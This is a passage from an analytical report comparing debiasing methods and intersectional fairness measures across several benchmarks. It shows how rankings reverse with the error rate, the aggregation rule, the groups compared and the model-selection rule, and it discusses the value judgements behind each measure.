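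INLP has a low FPR on Twitter, but it also misses more hate speech than the unconstrained network. In separate runs that measured TPRs, INLP found 38 per cent of the hate speech in the worst-off group and 73 per cent in the best-off group, compared with 77 and 96 per cent for the unconstrained network. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a limitation of repeated projection that may explain this. Each projection shrinks the vector that represents an example, and enough projections reduce it to zero.

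For Anxiety, the 2023 paper finds that every method except INLP levelled down. INLP is one of the worst methods at α = 0 but overtakes most of the others as α rises. Under the printed formula, a poor score at α = 0 means the groups' rates are close together, so INLP probably had both a narrow ratio and a fairly low worst-group FPR. The 2024 rerun only partly confirms this. INLP again lowered both the lowest and highest group FPRs, from 25 and 51 per cent under the unconstrained network to 22 and 49, but it had the widest ratio of the original five methods. Differences of 2 or 3 points are about as large as the spreads.

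### Adding data for small groups

In a 2024 follow-up, Maheshwari and colleagues test their own method of creating extra training examples for small groups. The method relies on the fact that a group such as African American men under 45 is the overlap of three larger parent groups: African American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45. In the Twitter data, that group has 3,277 tweets, while men as a whole have 14,171.

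The method works in four steps:

1. For a given group and label, it draws one example from each parent group with the same label.
2. It combines the examples' vectors into a new one. For positive examples, each parent gets a learned weight, and for negative examples, each feature of the vector gets one.
3. It trains these weights to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two samples, between the new examples and real ones from the group. A second term does the same for the parent groups.
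4. It trains the ordinary network on real and artificial examples together, with the same number from every group.

All groups share the same weights because many have too few examples to support their own. A classifier trained to tell artificial examples from real ones was right 52 per cent of the time on CelebA and 64 per cent on Numeracy and Anxiety, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the parent groups may not matter much. When the researchers used the parents of the opposite group instead (for African American men under 45, European American women over 45), IF was almost the same, at 0.40 against 0.39 on Anxiety and 0.29 against 0.27 on Twitter. The true parents had a clearer advantage on CelebA when the researchers used more attributes.

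The follow-up also adds a network trained with Foulds and colleagues' penalty on differential fairness. The Twitter results for all seven methods follow.

| | Balanced accuracy | Lowest FPR | Highest FPR | Highest ÷ lowest | DF | IF published | IF corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 81% | 18% | 46% | 2.6 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial | 79% | 18% | 48% | 2.7 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
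| FairGrad | 80% | 17% | 49% | 2.9 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| INLP | 66% | 8% | 26% | 3.3 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Fair MixUp | 81% | 18% | 46% | 2.6 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| DF penalty | 81% | 13% | 45% | 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Augmented data | 81% | 6% | 36% | 6.0 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The augmentation method ranks first on published IF, second to INLP on differential fairness and worst-group FPR, and last on the FPR ratio and corrected IF. INLP's lead again comes with a 15-point drop in balanced accuracy. The unconstrained network and Fair MixUp tie for first on the FPR ratio.

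The corrected IF is a poor guide in this case. Augmentation cut the worst-off group's FPR from 46 to 36 per cent and the best-off group's from 18 to 6, so both groups face fewer false accusations of hate speech. The corrected IF still ranks augmentation last because it reacts to the ratio between the two rates, and the best-off group's rate fell by two-thirds while the worst-off group's fell by less than a quarter. An auditor who followed it would keep the unconstrained network, under which both groups fare worse. The published form of IF ranks augmentation first, partly because it wrongly rewards the wider gap.

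The pattern also appears in the other datasets. The table shows the lowest and highest FPR with and without augmentation, and the method's rank among the seven.

| | Unconstrained | Augmented | Worst-group FPR | DF | IF published | IF corrected | FPR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 6%, 34% | 2%, 21% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Numeracy | 21%, 46% | 14%, 39% | 1 (tie) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
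| Anxiety | 25%, 51% | 13%, 35% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Twitter | 18%, 46% | 6%, 36% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The paper states that augmentation consistently had the best IF, but on Numeracy the adversarial network did better, with 0.42 against augmentation's 0.44. On CelebA and Twitter, the fall in worst-group FPR is large compared with the spreads, and on Anxiety it is moderately large. On Numeracy, the fall is 7 points, with spreads of 6 and 11.

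The follow-up reports no TPRs, so its evidence for augmentation is incomplete. Balanced accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, so if it stays the same while the overall FPR falls, the TPR must fall by the same number of points. On Twitter, balanced accuracy was 81 per cent with and without augmentation, so if the overall FPR fell along with the extreme groups' rates, the classifier also missed more hate speech. On CelebA, balanced accuracy dropped from 81 to 76 per cent, so the TPR must have fallen by 10 points more than the FPR.

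A network that gives the positive label less often would produce the same pattern. The generator's form was chosen to suit the FPR, and the levelling-down test covers only FPRs. It would help to compare augmentation with an unconstrained network whose threshold is raised until the two have the same overall FPR.

The adversarial network's gain on Numeracy in 2023 may have a similar explanation. It had lower FPRs than the unconstrained network but almost the same balanced accuracy. In the separate TPR runs, its TPRs were 55 per cent in the worst-off group and 81 per cent in the best-off group, compared with 61 and 87 per cent for the unconstrained network.

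### Choosing settings by the measure being reported

Each method has adjustable settings, such as the weight given to the adversary. In both benchmarks, these settings were chosen partly by a fairness score, which was differential fairness in the 2023 benchmark and IF at α = 0.5 in the 2024 benchmark.

The selection rule comes from Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues' *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022). Earlier studies had picked the settings with the highest accuracy on validation data, and the authors found that this did not always give a fairer model than the unconstrained one. They often found much fairer models at a negligible cost in accuracy. Maheshwari and Perrot apply the rule as follows:

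1. Train each method with every combination of settings for 50 epochs, and keep the models from the last five.
2. Find the method's highest validation accuracy, and discard every model more than 3 points below it.
3. Among the rest, take the model with the best fairness score.

The three-point limit is relative to each method's own best accuracy. INLP therefore qualified for the Twitter table with a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent, because none of its models did much better. A limit relative to the unconstrained network would probably have excluded INLP, which leads on worst-group FPR.

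In the 2024 benchmark, the reversed formula also influenced which models the researchers picked. Suppose one setting gives the worst and best groups FPRs of 42 and 10 per cent, and another gives 40 and 30. At α = 0.5 the printed IF is 0.33 for the first and 0.58 for the second, so the rule picks the first, although its worst-off group has a slightly higher FPR. The effect is hard to see in the published results. From 2023 to 2024, the ratio of highest to lowest FPR rose for all five original methods on CelebA but fell for four of the five on Numeracy.

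Tuning was also uneven, because adversarial training and Fair MixUp were each tested with seven values of their main setting, while the other methods used their authors' defaults. Testing more values makes finding a good one more likely, so part of the adversarial network's lead on CelebA and Numeracy could come from better tuning.

A method that ranks first on the measure used to select models may rank lower on another because nobody tuned it for that one. Selecting models by the reported measure is acceptable in itself, and the researchers selected on validation data and reported on test data. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how a developer can deliberately exploit differences between metrics by trying several and presenting the one that makes an algorithm look fair. A vendor with the 2024 Twitter results could call augmentation, INLP or the unconstrained network the fairest by citing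 a different published measure for each.

### Results that do not depend on the measure

No method beats the unconstrained network on all five measures in any of the 32 comparisons, which cover every dataset in the 2024 results and Numeracy and Twitter in the 2023 results. Methods usually fall short on the FPR ratio, because those that lower the worst group's FPR most tend to lower the best group's by an even larger proportion.

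Some methods lower both the highest and lowest group false-positive rates, so their results don't require weighing one against the other. The adversarial network does this on CelebA and Numeracy in both papers, and augmentation does it on all four datasets in the 2024 paper. This improves worst-group FPR and differential fairness calculated from specificity, but neither measure captures missed positives. The two papers share data, code and authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

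The draft of the 2023 paper has the most complete figures on the effect of adding attributes. The table gives the worst-group false-positive rate on CelebA.

| | 1 attribute | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 17% | 20% | 21% | 30% |
| Adversarial | 27% | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| FairGrad | 18% | 20% | 23% | 34% |
| Fair MixUp | 17% | 22% | 24% | 34% |

The rise along the first row is largely arithmetic, since dividing groups further cannot lower the worst rate. The comparison between rows is more informative, because it shows that the methods roughly match the unconstrained network with two attributes but all do worse with four. On Numeracy, the three methods beat the unconstrained network by 3 to 5 points with two attributes, but ranged from 2 points better to 2 points worse with three. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that most methods stop helping the worst-off group, or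 start harming it, as the number of attributes grows.

This fading appears in worst-group rates, so it does not depend on how a measure weighs gaps. There are exceptions, such as the adversarial network on CelebA with four attributes, which raised the worst-group FPR in the draft but lowered it in the published version. FairGrad, by contrast, raised the worst-group TPR on CelebA from 43 to 52 per cent in the draft but lost that gain in the published version (44 per cent, against 45 for the unconstrained network).

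One possible explanation is that the groups are small. FairGrad adjusts each group's weight after every batch of training examples, and a batch of 512 people split among 16 groups has about 32 from each. Maheshwari and Perrot warned that with few samples per group, a network may be fair on its training data but not on new data.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), a study by other researchers, reached a similar result for Fair MixUp. It tested the method on intersecting groups and measured violations of multicalibration. Fair MixUp reduced these violations only when it optimized for one group at a time, as its designers intended. Plain mixup, which blends training examples without regard to group, consistently made predictions fairer, while balancing the data by group and penalizing differences between groups made the results worse.

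## What other benchmarks show about rankings

The reversals on CelebA and Twitter come from one research group. Other teams have compared debiasing methods on medical images, patient records, biographies and census data, and their rankings often depend on the measure too. Depending on the study, a ranking can change with the error rate used, how the groups' results are combined into one number, which groups are included, or how much accuracy a method may lose.

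### The error rate

The most direct outside test of false-positive rates (FPRs) against specificities comes from medical imaging. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary classifier with six fairness methods, including its own, on 3,300 eye scans labelled for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays labelled for three conditions.

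The benchmark scores each method on two measures, both of which use the lowest group's true-positive rate divided by the highest group's. EOdds is 1 minus the average of this ratio and the same ratio for false-positive rates, so lower is better. EOM is the average of the true-positive ratio and the same ratio for specificities, so higher is better. Each measure is calculated separately for age, race and sex and then averaged over the three, so the comparison covers several attributes but not their intersections. The table gives the eye-scan results, with ranks in brackets. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

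| | EOdds | EOM | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.354 (7) | 0.874 (6=) | |
| FairBatch | 0.330 (6) | 0.877 (5) | −0.028 |
| GDRO | 0.323 (5) | 0.907 (2) | −0.011 |
| JTT | 0.273 (3) | 0.883 (4) | −0.061 |
| Adversarial | 0.290 (4) | 0.897 (3) | −0.008 |
| FaMI | 0.252 (2) | 0.874 (6=) | −0.061 |
| Kurian and colleagues' method | 0.226 (1) | 0.926 (1) | −0.006 |

FaMI, which trains a network to keep little information about protected attributes, ranks second on EOdds but ties for last on EOM. GDRO, which gives the worst-performing group more weight in training, moves from fifth on EOdds to second on EOM. The TPR part is identical in both measures, so these changes come entirely from replacing FPRs with specificities. However, the standard errors on EOdds are 0.03 to 0.05, so many methods with neighbouring ranks could swap places in a rerun.

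On the chest X-rays, the same replacement only swaps second and third place, because the specificity ratio exceeds the FPR ratio by a similar amount, 0.09 to 0.12, for all six fairness methods. On the eye scans, the difference varies more, from 0.25 to 0.46 depending on the method.

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) found a similar mixture in patient records. The study predicted strokes within two years among 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and measured two gaps across four race–gender groups: the gap in positive predictions, and the equalized-odds gap, which covers TPRs and FPRs. Before any debiasing, the random forest ranked first of seven model types on both gaps, the support vector machine second and the decision tree last. The order in between differed, with LightGBM third on positive predictions and fifth on equalized odds, and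 the neural network the reverse.

They then applied twelve debiasing techniques. Used alone, the techniques narrowed the equalized-odds gap in only 22.3 per cent of runs and the positive-prediction gap in 27.4 per cent, and on average they widened both. Combinations narrowed the gap in 26.2 per cent of runs on either measure. Among the best combinations, a random forest with reweighted data and a group-balanced ensemble had gaps of 0.012 in positive predictions and 0.014 in equalized odds. Also adjusting decisions near the threshold changed these to 0.006 and 0.018. Which version is fairer therefore depends on the measure, but the differences are tiny for a test set of 2,383 patients.

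*Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP* (Lalor, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested the language models BERT and RoBERTa on ten text-classification tasks with up to five attributes: gender, race, age, education and income. The models were tested before and after a debiasing method that separates gendered words from stereotyped ones in their internal representations. One measure divides the protected group's rate of positive predictions by the privileged group's, then adjusts for the same ratio in the true labels, so 1 is ideal. The other is the largest difference between any group's TPR and the overall TPR.

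On the numeracy task with all five attributes, both models' ratios improved after debiasing, but their TPR differences grew. RoBERTa's ratio fell from 3.91 to 3.24 while its TPR difference rose from 0.30 to 0.34. BERT's ratio fell from 3.23 to 3.04 while its TPR difference rose from 0.30 to 0.32. Six of the tasks have five attributes, which gives twelve before-and-after comparisons for the two models. The two measures both improved or both worsened in five comparisons, and one improved while the other worsened in another five. In the remaining two, one measure did not change. Many of the changes are only a few hundredths, which fits Lalor and colleagues' conclusion that the method preserved accuracy and did little about intersectional bias.

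### How the groups' results become one number

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, break a fairness measure into separate choices. A researcher picks a unit, which can be each group's raw rate, its gap from the average or its ratio to the average, and then a rule for combining the groups. Many of the rules in use are cases of the generalized mean,

M_p = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

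where v₁ to vₙ are the groups' values. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. A larger p gives large values more influence, and as p goes to infinity only the largest one counts.

Han and colleagues discuss the choice between gaps and ratios without testing it, but Lalor and colleagues' tables contain an extreme case of the two disagreeing. On the numeracy task with five attributes, a network that used static word vectors had by far the worst ratio of the models, 45.11, and the best TPR difference, 0.01. Its F1 score is blank in the table, which suggests that it almost never predicted high numeracy. If so, its rates were all near zero, and the 45.11 depends heavily on the pseudo-counts that Lalor and colleagues added.

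The threshold for a violation can matter as much as the groups being compared. In *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023) searched the hospital notes of 32,864 patients for words that cast doubt on what a patient reports, such as "claims" or "insists". They compared eight race–gender groups on four types of word. Of the 112 comparisons, 110 violated differential fairness and 69 violated subgroup fairness, but they found no violations when they checked race and gender separately. They attribute the difference largely to intersectionality, but the thresholds also differed. The separate checks used the 80 per cent rule, which corresponds to an ε of 0.2231, while the differential-fairness test allowed an ε of only 0.01, so two rates that differed by more than about 1 per cent of their value counted as a violation.

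*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, the 2021 paper by Subramanian and colleagues that extended the projection method INLP to several attributes, gives a cleaner test of the choice between an average and a maximum. They trained hate-speech classifiers on 23,000 tweets and tested them on 5,000, with four two-valued attributes, which make 80 groups when groups defined by only some of the attributes are included. Besides INLP, they trained a constrained network, which minimizes prediction error while limiting how far each group's TPR can be from the overall TPR. Each method used either single attributes, full intersections or all 80 groups. For each, they chose the version with the lowest average deviation on development data that lost at most 5 or 10 per cent of predictive performance. The table shows deviations in TPR across the 80 groups on the test data.

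| | Average, 5% | Largest, 5% | Average, 10% | Largest, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.102 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| INLP, single attributes | 0.079 | 0.333 | 0.076 | 0.242 |
| INLP, intersections | 0.083 | 0.312 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| INLP, all groups | 0.086 | 0.453 | 0.054 | 0.199 |
| Constrained, single attributes | 0.048 | 0.230 | 0.031 | 0.274 |
| Constrained, intersections | 0.063 | 0.254 | 0.043 | 0.172 |
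| Constrained, all groups | 0.059 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.150 |

With a 10 per cent allowance, the constrained network trained on single attributes has the lowest average deviation but the highest maximum deviation of the six debiased models. It treats most groups almost alike but at least one much worse. The paper describes the constrained network trained on all groups as the fairest on both measures, but the table supports this only for the maximum. With a 5 per cent allowance, INLP trained on all groups lowers the average from 0.102 without debiasing to 0.086, but raises the maximum from 0.338 to 0.453, so at least one group fares worse.

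The same paper also reports a case where the choice matters little. On a task that classifies biographies as those of nurses or surgeons, with gender and economic status as attributes, the constrained network trained on single attributes has the lowest maximum and the lowest average at both allowances, though it ties for the lowest average at 10 per cent.

Auditors must also choose whether to compare groups at all. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), researchers pretrained a chest X-ray classifier on synthetic images. On one dataset, performance rose in seven of eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity, but the fairness gap stayed at 0.149. An auditor who tracked only the gap would miss these gains.

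### Correlation with base rates

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, object that the largest gap between groups doesn't show which group has the higher rate. If the same groups come last under every algorithm, small gaps can add up across a person's life. Wang et al. therefore check whether the groups' true positive rates follow the same order as their base rates (the share of each group with a positive true label).

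They trained a small network and five fairness algorithms on census data from California, five times each. One algorithm adds Foulds and colleagues' penalty on differential fairness, and another is Kearns and colleagues' training method for subgroup fairness. The table shows results for predicting income in four race–gender groups. Rank 1 is the highest TPR, so if the groups were treated equally, each would average a rank of 2.5 over many runs.

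| | Largest TPR gap (points) | Average rank, group with lowest base rate | Average rank, group with highest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 13.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Cost-sensitive reductions | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Differential-fairness penalty | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Subgroup-fairness training | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Combination of group models | 18.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

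The differential-fairness penalty cut the gap by two-thirds, but the group with the highest base rate still ranked first in all five runs. Reweighting did best on both the gap and the ranks, so the measures broadly agree with four groups.

For larger numbers of groups, Wang and colleagues use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For every pair of groups, the analyst checks whether the base rates and the TPRs put the two in the same order. Then

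τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

so 1 means that the TPRs reproduce the order of the base rates exactly, 0 means no relation and −1 means a complete reversal. In their comparison with more groups, subgroup-fairness training had the smallest TPR gap, while reweighting did best on the correlation. Five of the six algorithms had a statistically significant correlation. The list of groups mattered as well, since subgroup-fairness training had only the fourth-smallest gap when there were four groups.

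Unlike the gap, which ignores the order of the groups, τ ignores the size of the differences between them. For four groups in rising order of base rate, TPRs of 70, 71, 72 and 73 per cent give a τ of 1, although the gap is three points. TPRs of 70, 50, 80 and 60 per cent give a τ of 0 with a gap of 30 points. Wang and colleagues propose using τ alongside the gap, and it would probably be a poor replacement.

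### The list of groups

Lalor and colleagues compare each protected group with the group that differs from it on every attribute, for example older women with younger men. Their ratio leaves out older men and younger women. In the 10/30/30/10 table from the first section, this design would compare Black women with white men, who both have an FPR of 30 per cent, so the ratio would indicate perfect equality.

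Recent audits of language models mostly compare models without debiasing them. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), for example, takes test items that mention one attribute, inserts a second and records the change in the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Claude 3.5, adding "White" to items about gender lowered the score on a recognition task by 0.118, and adding "Black" raised it by 0.170. For four other models, the changes ranged from −0.069 to +0.148, but the models' ranking hardly changed. In every version of the test, a DeepSeek model came first of the four and a Gemini model last, and the middle two swapped places only once.

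The choice of attributes can also reverse a finding. The six models in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* answered questions about race and income more accurately when the right answer fitted a stereotype. On questions about race and gender, five of the six were more accurate when the right answer contradicted one. When a question gave too little information, the models usually declined to pick anyone, which was correct but left few answers for calculating the subgroup measures.

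### How much accuracy a method may give up

Subramanian and colleagues' table contains one more reversal, which appears when only the permitted loss of accuracy changes. With a permitted loss of 5 per cent, INLP's average deviation is lowest when it uses single attributes and highest when it uses all 80 groups. With a permitted loss of 10 per cent, the order is reversed.

Most debiasing methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so each method produces a range of models. Plotting the best fairness reached at every level of accuracy gives a performance–fairness trade-off curve. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is fairer at every level of accuracy. Curves often cross, and researchers then usually compare one chosen model from each method.

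Han and colleagues tested how much the picking matters. They used biographies from 28 professions, with four groups defined by gender and economic status, and compared INLP with three adversarial methods called ADV, DADV and A-ADV. Their fairness score comes from TPR gaps. They picked one model per method under seven different rules, then measured its distance from a perfect model,

√((100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²)

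with both scores in per cent, so lower is better.

| Rule for picking the model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
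| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each of the four methods is best under at least one rule. A-ADV is best under three rules and worst under three others. The data, fairness measure and methods are the same under every rule, so only the choice of rule changes the ranking.

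The "highest fairness" row shows that a selection rule can choose a very inaccurate model, in this case an INLP model with 100 per cent fairness and 29.8 per cent accuracy. Professors make up 29.9 per cent of the training data, so the model probably labels everyone a professor, which would give all groups the same TPR within each profession.

To avoid picking a model, Han and colleagues calculate the area under the whole trade-off curve, where higher is better. DADV scores 44.5, A-ADV 44.0, ADV 43.6 and INLP 39.8. INLP is clearly behind, but the others are close together and the table gives no intervals for them. The area still depends on the fairness measure behind the curve, and an office can deploy only one point on the curve. Han and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the area only over acceptable levels of accuracy or fairness. Their simplest suggestion, and perhaps the most useful,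 is to publish a confusion matrix for each group. For 28 professions and four groups, that means 3,136 numbers, from which a reader can calculate most of the measures.

### When the choice matters little

Kobayashi and Nakao (2020), in *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias*, report agreement across six measures. Their method has three steps:

1. It applies an existing debiasing method to every pair of groups, so four groups need six runs.
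2. It gives each person a score, based mainly on how many of the runs that include their group label them positive.
3. It sets a threshold for each group that maximizes accuracy while keeping the measured disparity below a chosen limit.

The method was tested on the Adult and COMPAS data with four race–gender groups. It had the lowest disparity in parity of outcomes, equalized odds and equal opportunity, whether each was measured as a difference or as a ratio. On Adult, it reduced the equalized-odds disparity of an ordinary classifier from 0.19 to 0.03 as a difference and from 0.35 to 0.04 as a ratio. Its balanced accuracy on Adult was 0.74, compared with 0.77 when the same underlying method corrected for gender alone. On COMPAS there was no significant loss of accuracy.

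This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Step 3 tunes the thresholds to whichever measure is being reported, while the competing methods corrected for only one attribute at a time. The equalized-odds measure is also faulty, because it averages each group's TPR and FPR before comparing groups. A group with a TPR of 80 per cent and an FPR of 20 per cent has the same average as a group with 60 and 40, so the measure counts them as equal.

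Fairness measures also agree in newer work on tables of personal data. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes a method that adjusts correlations in the training data. One version reduced the intersectional gap in parity of outcomes by 38.5 per cent, in average odds by 42.2 per cent and in equal opportunity by 34.0 per cent. On the Adult data, the penalty in *MIFair* shrank the gaps between subgroups towards zero under each of three fairness definitions, though each run was evaluated with the same definition it was trained to satisfy.

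*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) offers a likely explanation. It applied seven debiasing methods to tabular tasks with several protected attributes. The methods generally raised the rate of positive predictions, the TPR and the FPR for the two least privileged groups, and lowered all three for the most privileged group. Lowering a group's threshold raises all three rates because it adds both true and false positives. If the least privileged groups start out lower on all three, the gaps shrink together, and it makes little difference which one an auditor reports. Earlier studies of image and text classifiers had mostly found levelling down, but in these tabular tasks the least privileged groups gained, provided that the positive label is something people want.

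## What each measure assumes about harm

Two invented cases illustrate the value judgements behind the measures. A fraud check wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest people in one group and 4 in 1,000 in another. A bail tool, which predicts who will commit a new crime if released, wrongly flags 20 in 100 defendants in one group and 40 in 100 in another. The bail tool's rates are those of the earlier classifier E, and they are plausible. *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) cites a 2016 ProPublica investigation, which found that the COMPAS risk score falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white defendants.

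### A fraud check and a bail tool

The table assumes two groups with equal numbers of true negatives. Higher values are worse in every row.

| | Fraud check | Bail tool |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rates (FPRs) | 0.1%, 0.4% | 20%, 40% |
| ε, FPR version | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| ε, specificity version | 0.003 | 0.288 |
| Largest gap | 0.3 points | 20 points |
| Worst-group FPR | 0.4% | 40% |
| γ, shares of negatives | 0.00075 | 0.05 |
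| IF corrected, α = 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| IF corrected, α = 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The fraud check is twice as unfair as the bail tool by the FPR version of ε. An auditor who chooses this version accepts that the ratio between groups' false positive rates matters however rare the errors are. This version also leaves out how bad an error is, since one group's expected loss is four times the other's whether a wrong flag costs an honest claimant a week's income or a year's. The gap between the groups' rates can be weighted by severity. A wrong fraud flag would have to be about 67 times as harmful as a wrong detention for the fraud check to create as large a gap in expected harm as the bail tool.

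One argument for using the ratio is that a large one may point to a fault in the system. If a check makes four times as many mistakes about one group, something in the data or the model probably works worse for that group, and the same fault could do more damage once the office starts flagging more people. Small error rates also add up over repeated checks. If the office checks every claimant monthly for ten years and the errors are independent, 11 per cent of honest people in one group and 38 per cent in the other get at least one wrong flag, which is not far from the bail tool's rates. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes about the same people, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but those people would be flagged more often.

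Under the specificity version, the ratio between groups' low false positive rates hardly affects ε, and the fraud check's ε is about a hundredth of the bail tool's. But this comparison depends on the period the auditor looks at. The chance of getting through *n* independent checks without a wrong flag is the specificity raised to the power *n*, so ε is *n* times as large. After 120 monthly checks, the fraud check's ε is 0.36, above the bail tool's 0.288.

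Under worst-group FPR, equality between groups has no value of its own. The bail tool would score 40 per cent whether it wrongly flagged nobody in the other group or 40 in every 100 people.

Size weighting, as in γ, measures harm by the share of the population affected, not the number of people. Suppose the fraud check covers 10 million honest claimants and the bail tool covers 10,000 defendants who would not reoffend. The worse-treated group gets 15,000 more wrong flags than the other group under the fraud check and 1,000 more under the bail tool, yet γ is 67 times as high for the bail tool. The weight also discounts small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a limit of 0.01 on γ gives essentially no protection to any group that makes up less than 1 per cent of the population.

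With α-intersectional fairness, the user has to make the judgement openly by choosing α. In the corrected form, the fraud check is less fair than the bail tool if α is below 0.39, and the bail tool is less fair if α is above 0.39.

### Whether differences in risk should count

The name "inframarginality" comes from a statistical problem. A group average includes people far from the decision threshold, so it cannot show whether the threshold was the same for everyone. The bail tool's rates of 20 and 40 per cent can arise from a single rule if the tool sorts defendants into those with a 20 per cent risk of reoffending and those with a 60 per cent risk, the risks are accurate in both groups, and the court detains everyone at 60 per cent.

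| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 900 | 700 |
| At 60% risk, detained | 300 | 400 |
| At 20% risk, released | 600 | 300 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 120 | 160 |
| Released, do not reoffend | 480 | 240 |
| FPR | 120/600 = 20% | 160/400 = 40% |

Group 2 has the higher FPR only because more of its members are at high risk. To bring the group's rate down to 20 per cent, the court would have to release 200 of the group's 400 high-risk defendants. That would free 80 people who would not reoffend and 120 who would, while people in group 1 with the same risk stayed in jail. Defenders of inframarginality conclude that an auditor must account for risk before calling a difference bias.

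Foulds and colleagues separate the statistical task of predicting from the economic task of deciding who gets what. Even if the 60 per cent in the table is accurate, they argue, whether to respond with jail is a question of policy. They attribute much of the difference in risk to unjust conditions, so they prefer parity of outcomes and consider error-rate measures weaker from a civil rights perspective.

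A "weaker" measure is not necessarily easier to satisfy. In the table, the tool detains 33 per cent of group 1 and 57 per cent of group 2. Equalising detention rates would require cutting group 2's rate to 33 per cent, and equalising FPRs would require cutting it to 29 per cent. A defender of inframarginality would therefore object to both targets.

Foulds and colleagues make an exception for systems whose harm comes from incorrect predictions, such as face recognition. The fraud check seems to fit that exception. Outcome parity would require the office to flag the same share of every group regardless of how much fraud each group commits, which would not specifically protect honest claimants. The bail tool is harder to classify, because detention harms people whether or not the prediction was right. Neither side can settle the case from the data alone, since one relies on a claim about why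 risks differ and the other on a claim about what courts owe future victims.

A recent US Justice Department opinion takes a position close to the inframarginal one. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Office of Legal Counsel, led the federal personnel office to drop the employee selection guidelines. It concerns disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be illegal if it falls more harshly on one group. According to the opinion, a worker who sues must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, because employers should not answer for "racial disparities they did not create". Foulds and colleagues' main measure is meant to detect those disparities. Their bias amplification measure, which subtracts the inequality already in the data, is closer to the opinion's test.

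The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate impact claims.

### Whether a narrower gap is worth anything by itself

Himmelreich and colleagues distinguish three views of what makes a distribution fair. Egalitarians want everyone to have the same amount. Prioritarians hold, in Derek Parfit's words, that "benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are". Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. Four versions of the bail tool illustrate the difference between the first two views. Suppose the two groups have equal numbers of defendants who would not reoffend, and a prioritarian counts each wrong flag in group 2, the disadvantaged group, twice.

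| Version | FPR, group 1 | FPR, group 2 | Gap | Worst-group FPR | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 40% | 20 | 40% | 100 |
| Q | 40% | 40% | 0 | 40% | 120 |
| R | 5% | 40% | 35 | 40% | 85 |
| S | 39% | 39% | 0 | 39% | 117 |

A strict egalitarian sees some improvement from P to Q, although Q only adds wrong detentions. This is the levelling-down problem, and a prioritarian sees no gain. The egalitarian can reply that Q is better in one respect without being better overall, because mistakes about one group no longer count for less than mistakes about the other.

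A gap can also cause harm indirectly. Wrongly detained people may lose jobs to people who stayed free, so group 2 could be worse off under R than under P even though its own FPR is the same. But prioritarians can count this as a further loss to group 2. The disagreement is about whether the gap is still objectionable once the sum includes all such losses.

Worst-group FPR is an extreme form of the worst-off-first view. It ranks S ahead of R, even though choosing S means the court wrongly detains an extra 34 in 100 people in group 1 to spare 1 in 100 in group 2. A prioritarian would agree with that ranking only if harm to group 2 counted more than 34 times as much as harm to group 1. Worst-group FPR also ties P, Q and R, so it ignores improvements for group 1. Average FPR would count those improvements but ignore who bears the errors.

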